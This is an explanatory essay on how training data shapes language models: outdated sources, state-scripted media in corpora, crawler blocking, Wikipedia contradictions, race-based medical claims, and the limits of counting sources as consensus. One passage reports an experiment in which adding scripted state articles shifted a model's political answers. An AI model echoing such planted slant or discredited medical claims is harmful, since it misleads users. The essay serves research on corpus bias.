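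Apart from the leaks, these models present old views as current. Ranke-4B's team reports that when the 1913 version is asked about the gravest dangers to peace, it cites tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Germany and Austria. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. The developers chose only the dates of the sources, but that choice also determined much of the models' output about politics and other people.

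A cutoff of 1913 doesn't give a model the outlook of that year, though. TypewriterLM's corpus covers two centuries, with most of its text from 1800 to 1900. When Luo and colleagues asked the model what "matches" meant, it described matching one thing with another and didn't mention the kind struck to make fire. It explained "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, but for "train" it described railway cars behind a locomotive. Each question got only one answer, but the answers fit the pattern of the page counts for Adams and Baker, since older meanings can outweigh newer ones in any corpus that spans a long period.

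Old Chinese text is even harder to date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840, using large public collections that don't record when a book was written. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. That rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus had little text from after 1644 but contained thousands of references to rulers and writers from after 1840.

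Liu rebuilt the corpus with the help of a language model that classified books by their titles and opening lines, then trained a new model on 12,262 of them. The test used year-by-year histories compiled after the cutoff. Relative to a modern model's, the new model's surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. The rise was gradual, starting from a low point for events of the 1770s. The main court records in the corpus end in 1820. In a related experiment with smaller models, adding later court records reduced the increase from 33% to 16%, and the results with and without those records diverged from the 1820s, when the added records begin. The test therefore shows which records a corpus covers, which a single cutoff year summarizes only roughly. Liu still found at least four whole books in the rebuilt corpus that appear to have been written after 1840.

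### Dating, updating and deleting text

The most direct remedy is for the developer to put the date of writing before each training document, much like a source label. Kocur notes earlier work by Dhingra and colleagues that made dates explicit in a model so that users could ask about facts at a given time. In the invented example, date labels would let the model connect Adams with the first nine years and Baker with the tenth.

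But someone has to find the right dates, and work on historical models shows that library records and simple rules often get them wrong. Kocur found 13 scans from a collection of modern editions that the archive's date field had not revealed. Dates within the text can mislead too. A scanning error had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopaedia, and a genuine document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan was due to end then. A document's date may also differ from that of the events it describes, as with a 1920 history of the seventeenth century.

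Date labels work best for facts that have changed. For an overturned belief, the model also has to learn that newer evidence should replace the older view, even in answers about the past. A retracted paper's publication date may mislead, because a recent paper can still have been withdrawn. Somebody would have to update the label to record the retraction.

After pretraining, users and developers can also specify a date. Zhao and colleagues tried adding "as of year" and a date to their questions, along with five examples whose answers were correct for that year. This improved Llama 2's answers, but further training worked better. They trained the model on the target year's answers to 5,000 undated questions that it had already shown some ability to answer correctly. On new questions from different Wikipedia pages, training for 2022 raised the model's score on that year's answers by up to 62%,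 and training for 2010 made its score for that year up to 2.8 times as high.

These results suggest that the newer answers were often already in the weights, and that the model needed training to select them. If so, a developer in the Adams and Baker example could make Baker the usual answer without deleting the 1,800 old pages. In another version of the training, Zhao and colleagues had the model state the year of its latest information before it answered. A user can then see that an answer may be old, even if the model has no newer one.

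Further training can also shift a model towards the wrong date. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on old names for birds made it answer as if it were the nineteenth century. A developer who trains a model on historical documents for a narrow purpose may therefore need to check its answers on unrelated modern subjects.

Selecting among stored answers can't supply information the model never learned. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models on web text collected in different years, then gave each one further training on the tasks used to test it. Even after this further training, the models did worse when the test material was older or newer than the pretraining text. The effect was stronger in larger models. These tasks measured more than factual recall, so the result is compatible with the improvement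 Zhao and colleagues found.

Developers can instead continue pretraining on recent text. Kocur cites a study of eight tasks by Luu and colleagues in which this recovered only part of the performance lost over time. Pęzik and colleagues also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model had already learned. Older pages can also outnumber newer ones. With 1,800 pages for Adams and 200 for Baker, a developer would need to include each newer page ten times to give Baker a majority, and would have to know that Baker had replaced Adams in the post.

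Deleting the old pages would give Baker a corpus share of 100%. It would also leave the model with no evidence about who held the post five years before the cutoff, so the model might name Baker for that year too. Old pages also contain many facts that haven't changed, some of which appear nowhere else. Longpre and colleagues found that newer web text made models worse on older material, which suggests that such losses would be noticeable.

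The case for deletion is weaker still for overturned beliefs. Someone reading a medical record from 1980 may need to know what doctors advised then, and a model trained only on the current advice can't explain why it changed. Keeping the old advice alongside the evidence against it would preserve that history. The developer would still have to make sure the model gives the current advice to a parent who asks where to put a baby to sleep.

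Deleting retracted papers is easier to justify, since few users need their findings presented as valid research. A developer could remove every paper in the corpus that appears on a list of retractions. That would still leave news reports, reviews and later studies that repeat the findings, often without naming the paper in a way that software can match. Removing all of these would also delete sound research that mentions the retracted paper only in passing.

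## Biased and incomplete sources

An up-to-date corpus can still mislead. It may contain false statements, cover some true facts far more than others, or omit some facts altogether.

### Error, slant and omission

An invented country whose government controls the press can illustrate error, slant and omission. An error is a false statement, such as a report that a bridge opened in March when it opened in May. Slant is a systematic bias in what sources say or leave out. If newspapers print twenty articles about the bridge's opening ceremony and one about its cost, which was double the budget, all the articles may be accurate, but together they make the government look good. An omission is a fact missing from the corpus. If two workers died building the bridge and nobody wrote about it, a model can't learn of the deaths from the corpus.

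A checker can find errors by taking one sentence at a time. That doesn't work for slant or omission, which only become visible when someone compares the whole corpus with the world. Suppose that the country completes 100 public projects, 50 on time and 50 late, and that newspapers report 45 of the punctual projects and 5 of the late ones. Write p for the true share of punctual projects, r for the chance that the press reports a punctual project, and s for the chance that it reports a late one. The share of punctual projects in the corpus is

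rp / (rp + s(1 − p)) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%

Even if all 50 reports are accurate, a model that matches their frequencies gives "on time" a probability of 0.9 when it continues a sentence about a project absent from its training data. With greedy decoding, it writes "on time" for every such project. The developer can't recover the true share of on-time projects from the corpus, because the reports would look the same if the press covered every project equally and 90% of them were on time. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would need to know r and s, which takes evidence from outside the newspapers.

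### State-scripted news in an open corpus

Governments that control the media produce this kind of slant on a large scale. The most detailed study of whether it reaches language models is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). The paper combines six studies because companies rarely disclose their corpora and no single test can follow a text from a newspaper to a chatbot's answer. Five of the six concern China.

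The first study looked for state text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from web crawls, which contains 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. The team had two collections for comparison. One contained news articles that the state had scripted for newspapers, and the other came from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. Software divided each text into runs of five words, counted the runs, and computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of counts, a and b:

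similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no five-word run in common score 0. The team counted a document as a match if it scored 0.2 or above, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, part of its website. For example, two texts that each contain 100 distinct five-word runs reach that threshold if they share 20 of them.

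About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. That is roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times the share from Baidu, a Chinese company whose sites include an online encyclopaedia. The rates were much higher on political subjects, peaking at 24% for documents that mention the party's plenums (meetings of its central committee).

The comparison with Wikipedia probably exaggerates the gap. The team identified state text by its wording, wherever it appeared, but Wikipedia only by its web address, which misses copies on other sites. Cheng and colleagues found many such copies in English corpora. A match also means only that two texts share wording, so a blog post that quotes a government statement at length to attack it could count as a match.

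UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the 3.1 million matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a developer who excluded all of those domains would still keep about 2.7 million. Reposting also weakens source cues, because a model that has learned to discount a state newspaper is less likely to discount the same paragraph on a hobby site.

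CulturaX is not the corpus of any commercial chatbot, and a company could have filtered such text out of its training data. The second study therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases and checked whether they could finish them. *Memorization Evidence* describes how the team used a statistical method to pick 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of general web text, each 20 units long. The models continued the phrases with greedy decoding. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's ending into the real one was less than 40% of the length.

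The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as their rate for general web text. Official Chinese prose uses many set formulas, so a model might complete some phrases from knowing the style without having memorized the sentence. But it would still have had to learn the style from its training data, and the result is hard to explain if companies had removed most text of this kind.

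### Adding scripted articles to a model's training

State text may be in a corpus without changing a model's answers, so Waight and colleagues tested its effect in their third study. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media, or ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then compared each resulting model's answers with those of a version without the extra pretraining. If the extra text made no difference, each version would give the answer more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time.

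After further training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons on Chinese prompts about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was and that power lay with the central government. The further-trained model answered that it was not and that China's socialist system was a form of democracy.

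*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three sets of documents moved the answers in the same direction, though scripted news moved them furthest. Ordinary Chinese web text is therefore a better baseline than the untouched model for judging what scripting adds, and the effect measured against it is smaller than the 80% figure suggests. That figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so many small shifts could produce it.

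The extra training also affected answers in other languages, most of all traditional Chinese and Japanese. Both share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, so the model processes some of the same tokens. A state's domestic news can therefore affect answers to people who never read its language, although the effect is weaker when the scripts are less similar.

The experiment favoured the scripted articles because they were added last. The researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents are likely to influence a model more. In an ordinary pretraining run, the same 6,400 articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. The experiment shows that scripted text can cause more favourable answers, but not how much of it would be needed to do so in a commercial model.

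### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from scripted news, they should answer more favourably in Chinese than in English, because most of that news is in Chinese. The fourth and fifth studies tested this prediction on commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Outsiders can compare a model's answers in the two languages without seeing its weights or corpus.

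Nine annotators compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each prompt had used. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the result was no different from chance. This counts against the idea that the models are simply more polite or positive in Chinese, since that would have raised the figure for every subject.

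The team also used language models as judges, which allowed many more comparisons. The pattern held for questions the researchers wrote and for real users' questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In these automated tests, the pattern also extended to Russia and North Korea, which is slightly at odds with the annotators' result for subjects other than China. One possible reason is that Chinese state media also write warmly about friendly governments, but the tests don't establish this.

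A more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate. The annotators judged which answer reflected better on China, and nobody checked the answers against the facts. The English answer isn't a neutral standard, because English-language news about China has its own slant. A developer can easily use outside sources to check whether China holds competitive national elections. If the question is whether China's leaders have governed well, the gap between the languages shows that two bodies of text differ, and the developer still has to decide what a good answer would be.

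### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern is peculiar to China. They chose 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, so that text in the language comes largely from one media system. *Cross-National Audit* describes about 135 political questions per country, each asked in English and in the local language. Language models judged which answer was more favourable to the country's leaders and institutions. The team then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

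In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to favour those in power more than English answers did. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, and in some countries the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

The researchers stress that this result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways that could affect a model. Some of their languages have little text online, and companies may put less work into post-training for them. Either could make answers in Turkmen blander or more deferential than answers in Danish, even without state scripting. The Chinese case study includes an experiment, which makes the training-data explanation more plausible, but it can't rule out other causes in each of the 37 countries.

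The researchers do not accuse anyone of planting text. They have no evidence that governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies meant to please those governments. They expect the incentive to influence models to grow as the models become a larger part of people's lives.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time the article appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it covered. The audits of political answers had used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. The team therefore repeated the work on models available in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

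*Model Audit* reports that every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The test used 828 questions about six countries, and a panel of six language models, rather than one model, judged the answers. The newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases. Part of that increase may come from the method, because the newer models were allowed longer continuations and the software now searched the whole continuation for the closest match.

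Refusals make the old and new figures harder to compare. In the original article, an answer such as "I can't discuss this" went to the judge like any other, and it usually lost. The repeat dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model may well refuse the most sensitive questions most often, and the remaining questions would then understate or distort its lean.

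Comparing one model's answers in different languages can miss a bias that the answers share, as DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, shows. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, but the English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's political system in the government's own terms.

To catch such cases, the team also compared models with one another in the same language. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every competitor a strength, s, and sets the chance that one beats another at

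P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Here one competitor "beats" another when a judge finds its answer more favourable to the country in question. *Cross-Model Audit* tested nine models in two languages and counted each model-language pair as a separate competitor. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average competitor. By the formula above, it would win about 98% of comparisons with an average competitor.

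### Gaps in what people write and share

Some text is missing from a corpus because of censorship, but many gaps arise because some people write more than others, or because publishers keep developers from accessing their work.

Wikipedia shows how a source's writers shape its coverage. Surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, have repeatedly found that more than 80% of its volunteer editors are men. Roughly one in five of its English-language biographies is about a woman. Editors' interests partly explain this, as do Wikipedia's rules, which require that independent, published sources have already covered a subject in some depth. A scientist whose country has few newspapers, or whose work journalists ignored, may not meet that requirement, however important the work was. Even careful editors who follow the rule therefore repeat omissions from the press and academic publishing.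 The Chinese government blocks the site, so fewer people in China can correct or extend it.

Gaps in Wikipedia's coverage matter even though Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of Olmo 3's corpus. Many other sites copy Wikipedia, and researchers often use it to write test questions. A subject that Wikipedia lacks therefore tends to be missing from the tests too, and a developer who measures accuracy with them won't see that the model answers questions about it poorly.

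Publishers create another kind of gap when they block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A site can post a file called robots.txt that asks particular crawlers to stay away. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited the permissions of about 14,000 web domains that supply common training corpora. They found that within a year, such requests came to cover at least 5% of all the tokens in C4, the web corpus that Kandpal and colleagues used. The share was higher, at least 28%, for tokens from C4's most actively maintained sources.

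By March 2026, most major established news sites were blocking the leading AI companies' crawlers, according to FDD (2026), a policy institute in Washington. State media usually allow crawling and rarely charge readers. This difference in access can tilt a corpus toward state media even if no article changes. Suppose state and independent outlets each publish 100 articles about a conflict, and the independent outlets block access to 80 of theirs. The state outlets' share of the available articles rises from 50% to 83% (100 of 120).

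The same imbalance affects retrieval. FDD points out that chatbots with web search tend to link to sources that anyone can open, so they often send users to state media instead of newspapers behind paywalls. Retrieval can still supply a missing fact, but it doesn't correct a slant caused by which publishers are free to read. Blocking crawlers also makes the problem of outdated text worse. If a newspaper asks crawlers to stay away in 2024, the corpus keeps the articles they copied in 2019 but misses the new ones.

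Language is a larger source of imbalance than either. English accounts for a little under half of Common Crawl's pages, although only about one person in twenty speaks it as a first language. Some developers go further. The Olmo 3 team, for example, removed all non-English pages from its web text. Such filtering leaves out a village history that exists only in Quechua, and a model's account of Peru then depends on what people wrote about Peru in English.

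Adding text in more languages would fill some of these gaps, but that text would have its own slant. In a language with few writers online, a single ministry or broadcaster can supply much of the text on a political subject. Waight and colleagues' comparison of countries suggests what may happen when a government controls those few sources. A developer who wants better coverage of a small language may have to choose between too little text and text that comes mostly from the state.

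### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Even a well-kept source contains errors, and Wikipedia is one of the few for which researchers have measured a minimum level of error. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for statements that contradict others elsewhere in the encyclopaedia. For example, one article says that a French nobleman born in 1492 received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table of the dukes dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

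The team drew 700 single facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. For each one, a system built on a language model searched the rest of the site for conflicting facts. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed conflicts for 23 of them. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopaedia, the interval corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts.

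The true rate of contradiction is probably higher than 3.3%, because the system misses some conflicts. But 3.3% isn't an error rate, because both statements in a conflict count as contradicted, and one of them is often right. The method also can't find a mistake that every article repeats, since no article contradicts it. It is best at catching slips. In a larger set of 331 confirmed contradictions, 54.7% were differences in numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a year.

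Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, such as 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, since even the mathematics rate is well above it. It seems reasonable to expect more conflicts in history, which has many dates, but the published figures only weakly support any exact comparison.

Contradictions also appear in the tests that developers use. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have settled answers, 4.0% of the examples conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for fact-checking software, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported did. A model could lose marks for giving the answer in one Wikipedia article because the test's author had read another.

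Better tools help editors somewhat. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same time when they used the team's system. An editor still has to consult the original sources to determine which side of a contradiction is right.

### Race-based claims in medicine

In medicine, a mistake can be widespread, consistent and backed by respected sources. Until recently, many laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that included the patient's race. One common version, from 2009, multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. If the formula gave a patient who wasn't Black a result of 55, it gave a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same blood test, about 64. Doctors treat a value that stays below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the multiplier could hide the disease. In 2021, a task force of American kidney specialists recommended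 a formula without race, but the older one remains in years of papers, textbooks and online calculators.

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four commercial chatbots nine questions on discredited medical claims about race. They asked each model every question five times, and physicians reviewed all 45 answers per model. Every model made such claims in at least some of its answers.

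The results varied by question. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race and justified it with false statements about muscle mass, whether or not the question mentioned a Black patient. All the models gave race-based answers about lung capacity when the question mentioned race, and none did otherwise. They all described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. But they all correctly denied that white people have larger brains, and GPT-4 correctly denied a racial difference in pain threshold every time.

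Omiye and colleagues suggest that post-training may have corrected the models on subjects where misinformation is notorious, but left less familiar false claims in place. This would fit the results, because a claim about brain size is an obvious target for correction, while a kidney formula looks like routine medicine. They couldn't check the explanation because the companies didn't disclose how they trained the models. The models date from 2023 and companies have since replaced them, so the study is evidence about how such claims survive in a model, not about what chatbots now tell patients. Answers to the same question differed between runs, so running each question only once could miss the problem.

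Medical text can also mislead even when every record is accurate. Deb and Rodman (2024) note in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race in AI Models* that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain compared with white patients'. A hospital's files may correctly record that a Black patient received a lower dose of pain medication. A model trained on many such files may learn that Black patients need less medication, although the files only show that they received less.

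*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related pattern in predictions GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made from real patient cases. The models tended to project higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients, in line with actual disparities in care. Such a projection could be correct as a prediction of what hospitals will do, but a doctor who uses it to decide what a patient needs repeats the disparity. A developer can't fix this problem by deleting false sentences from the corpus, because the same sentence can be good evidence for one question and bad evidence for another.

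*Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of models' answers about childhood obesity, cites growing evidence that leading commercial models reproduce and sometimes amplify demographic biases.

### Does a political lean come from the corpus?

A political lean in a chatbot's answers may come from post-training or from the test that measured it, rather than from the sources.

There is good evidence that post-training affects whose opinions a model reflects. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of different groups of people. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while the answers of models post-trained on human ratings shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthier people. Both kinds of model had learned from web text, so the corpus alone can't explain the difference.

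Feng, Park and colleagues did the opposite experiment in the same year. They continued the pretraining of two small models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit discussions, and the models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the lean of the added text. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 also found an effect from added text. Post-training alone can't explain that result, because the comparison model had received instruction training without the extra documents. Both experiments show that a corpus can produce a political lean, but not how much of the lean in any commercial chatbot comes from its corpus.

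The choice of test can matter as much as either. Many studies force a model to agree or disagree with statements from a political quiz. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that models often answered differently when they weren't forced to choose, and that small changes in wording could also change their answers. This criticism applies less to the state-media study, which compared full written answers. But that study's results could also depend on its methods, including machine translation, the use of language models as judges and the treatment of refusals. Human and automated judges agreed on China, so these choices are unlikely to have created the whole effect.

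Comparing languages within one model doesn't fully separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training. If a company collects most of its ratings in English, post-training may have made the English answers more critical of every government and left the Chinese answers closer to the base model. The annotators' results were at chance on subjects other than China, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out a correction that affected answers about China in particular. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro's favourable English answers could come from a larger amount of Chinese state text, whose effect spread across languages, or from deliberate post-training.

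A more direct test would be to ask a base model and the chatbot built from it the same questions in both languages. A gap in the base model's answers would suggest that the corpus caused it, and different sources might reduce it. If the gap appeared only after post-training, replacing the sources would probably do little to reduce it. Outsiders can run this test on models such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, but not on most commercial chatbots, whose base models are not released.

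## Why consensus is hard to define and to put into data

A developer who can't check every disputed claim could train a model on whatever most sources agree on. The argument for this is that most sources give the same answer on many questions, and their agreement is evidence that the answer is true, so the model should learn it.

People reason this way all the time, and someone with no medical training usually does well to believe what nearly all doctors believe. To carry out the plan, the developer first has to decide what counts as a source and when two sources that agree should count as one. The plan seems easier than that because pretraining already teaches a model how often each answer appears, and greedy decoding picks the most common one.

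### Counting independent sources

The best-known mathematical case for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that every source has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the sources make their mistakes independently. The theorem states that the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of sources grows, and that this probability approaches 1. With 101 sources, it is

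P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs from k = 51 to k = 101, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sources are right. The table gives the result for several group sizes.

| Number of sources | Majority right if each source is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each source is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
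| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The majority view of a large group of sources is therefore very reliable if each source is slightly better than a coin toss, and almost always wrong if each is slightly worse. Which kind of group it is can't be inferred from the count alone. If 60 sources support A and 41 support B, that is evidence for A if the sources are usually right on such questions, but evidence for B if they are usually wrong, as they may be about a popular misconception.

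Sources also differ in quality, and adding weak ones can make the majority view less accurate. If one source is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 55% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only about 75% of the time, because the two weaker sources sometimes outvote the better one.

The assumption that sources are independent causes more trouble. Suppose a news agency reports that a factory fire killed 12 people, and ten newspapers print its story without checking it. Three reporters investigate separately, and each reports nine deaths. A count of articles would favour the figure of 12 by ten to three, even though those ten articles all rely on one report.

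To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 12 and 9 are the only possible answers and equally likely at the start, and that the agency and each reporter are right 70% of the time. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If the ten articles were independent, the odds of 12 deaths would be

(7/3)¹⁰⁻³ ≈ 377 to 1

which is a probability of 99.7%. But the ten articles carry only the agency's evidence, so the odds are (7/3)¹⁻³ ≈ 0.18, a probability of about 16%.

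Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a general rule for such cases. Let X and Y be two sources that both assert a claim H. Together, they multiply the odds of H by

[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)]

If Y is just as likely to repeat X's false claims as X's true ones, the right-hand fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman calls Y a non-discriminating reflector of X. This holds even if Y repeats only 40% of X's claims, as long as the rate is the same for true and false ones. A newspaper that prints 80% of an agency's true stories and only 40% of its false ones doubles the odds that a story it prints is true. To count articles properly, a developer would have to know whether each publisher would have caught a mistake, and articles rarely contain that information.

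Some philosophers defend counting sources. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a reader with no evidence that sources depend on one another may presume that they don't, and count how many support each view. Goldman replies that people who work in the same field very often influence one another, directly or through someone they have all read, so independence is a poor default assumption. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that relying on such counts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

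An imitator could add evidence in at least one way. If newspapers drop agencies that often embarrass them, having many subscribers suggests that an agency has a good record. But someone who already knows the agency's record learns nothing more from the tenth copy of its story.

Even occasional copying can make a majority less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model in which voters copy an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judge for themselves. If 101 sources judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If one of them is the leader and the other 100 each copy its answer 10% of the time, that falls to about 73%. If they each copy it half the time, the majority nearly always sides with the leader, so it is right only about 55% of the time, the same as the leader alone.

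Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never communicate may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. Suppose that on 80% of questions the evidence is good and each source is right 70% of the time, and that on the other 20% the evidence is misleading and each source is right 30% of the time. On average, a source is right 62% of the time. If the sources' errors were independent, a majority of 101 would be right more than 99% of the time. Because they share their evidence, the majority is right on nearly all of the questions with good evidence and almost none of the others, or about 80% overall, and adding more sources can't raise that figure.

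This still leaves a case for majorities, since 80% is better than 62%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a theorem of this kind, in which large crowds can be wrong but do better than small groups. Their theorem is a more defensible reason to trust a majority than Condorcet's, which assumes an independence that published text rarely has.

### Whose agreement counts

Consensus could mean agreement among the public, people who write online, or experts, and these groups may disagree. A poll of the public on whether antibiotics cure a cold could have a different result from a poll of doctors. A count of web pages could differ from both, because clinics and health sites publish far more on the subject than most patients do.

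Corpus share comes closest to a vote among people who write online, in which each writer gets as many votes as they have statements in the corpus and people who never write get none. Few people would defend settling a medical question that way, so a developer who wants consensus to be evidence of truth will probably want expert consensus.

A developer who wants to use expert consensus needs a way to identify the experts. Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. On this definition, a person can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert. But to check someone's expertise directly, the developer would have to know which of that person's beliefs are true, and would then have no need for the expert.

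Goldman looks for indirect evidence that could help a novice, someone who can't judge the disputed question. A company that trains a model on every subject is a novice in most of them.

Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to collect, but they partly record agreement with existing experts, because a university awards a degree when a student has mastered the methods and basic claims that the examiners accept. If a whole field is mistaken, its degrees will certify people who share the mistake. Goldman cites a critique by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who doubted that mental health professionals had real expertise despite their many credentials.

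A novice can also watch two experts argue. Most of their premises will be too technical to judge, but the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that quick and fluent replies can come from coaching.

Financial interests are often easier for outsiders to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias needn't explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs. But a developer who counted these papers equally would find a larger favourable majority as companies paid for more of them.

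Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a question that only experts can answer today may later become easy for anyone. In his example, few people can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to see for themselves. A novice can infer that someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right is an expert. A developer could use the same method for weather forecasts or claims about which repair will fix an engine. It is less useful in ancient history, where new evidence seldom settles a dispute in a way that outsiders can check.

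*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices can't settle such disputes by assessing the subject matter, but doubts that these methods, which assess the experts instead, let novices reliably pick the right one.

Even after a developer has identified some experts, the view held by more of them isn't necessarily the one to trust. Goldman imagines a case in which creationists outnumber evolutionary scientists, and he wouldn't advise a novice to side with the creationists. He assumes that they depend more on their movement's leaders than the scientists do, so each additional creationist adds less evidence. But he allows that a novice may be right to side with the majority when it includes nearly all the experts and they reached their views at least partly on their own. The argument for following consensus is therefore strongest when experts barely disagree.

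### When majorities contradict each other

Even with a fair count of well-chosen sources, the majority answers to several questions may not fit together. Suppose three medical reference works disagree about a drug:

| Source | It lowers blood pressure (P) | It is safe in pregnancy (Q) | It lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
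| Reference B | Yes | No | No |
| Reference C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reference work is consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. If a model learned those answers, one user could read that the drug lowers blood pressure, another that it is safe in pregnancy, and a third that these two claims are not both true.

A majority can accept every premise of an argument and still reject its conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. One judge may find that a valid contract existed but that the defendant didn't break it. A second may find that no valid contract existed but that the defendant's conduct would have broken one. If a third finds for the claimant on both points, two of the three judges support the claimant on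 each point, but only one would hold the defendant liable.

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the views of two or more sources into one set of views on P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". They require the rule to work for every combination of consistent views, ignore which source holds which view, and treat all propositions alike. No rule that meets these requirements can guarantee a result that is complete, is consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

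A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these demands. If it takes every answer from Reference A, the answers will be consistent, but the developer then has to justify choosing A. The group can instead vote only on P and Q and derive the rest, but it then accepts "P and Q" although two of the three sources contradict it. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. Together these claims support the purchase, but each employee rejects one of them, so all three oppose it.

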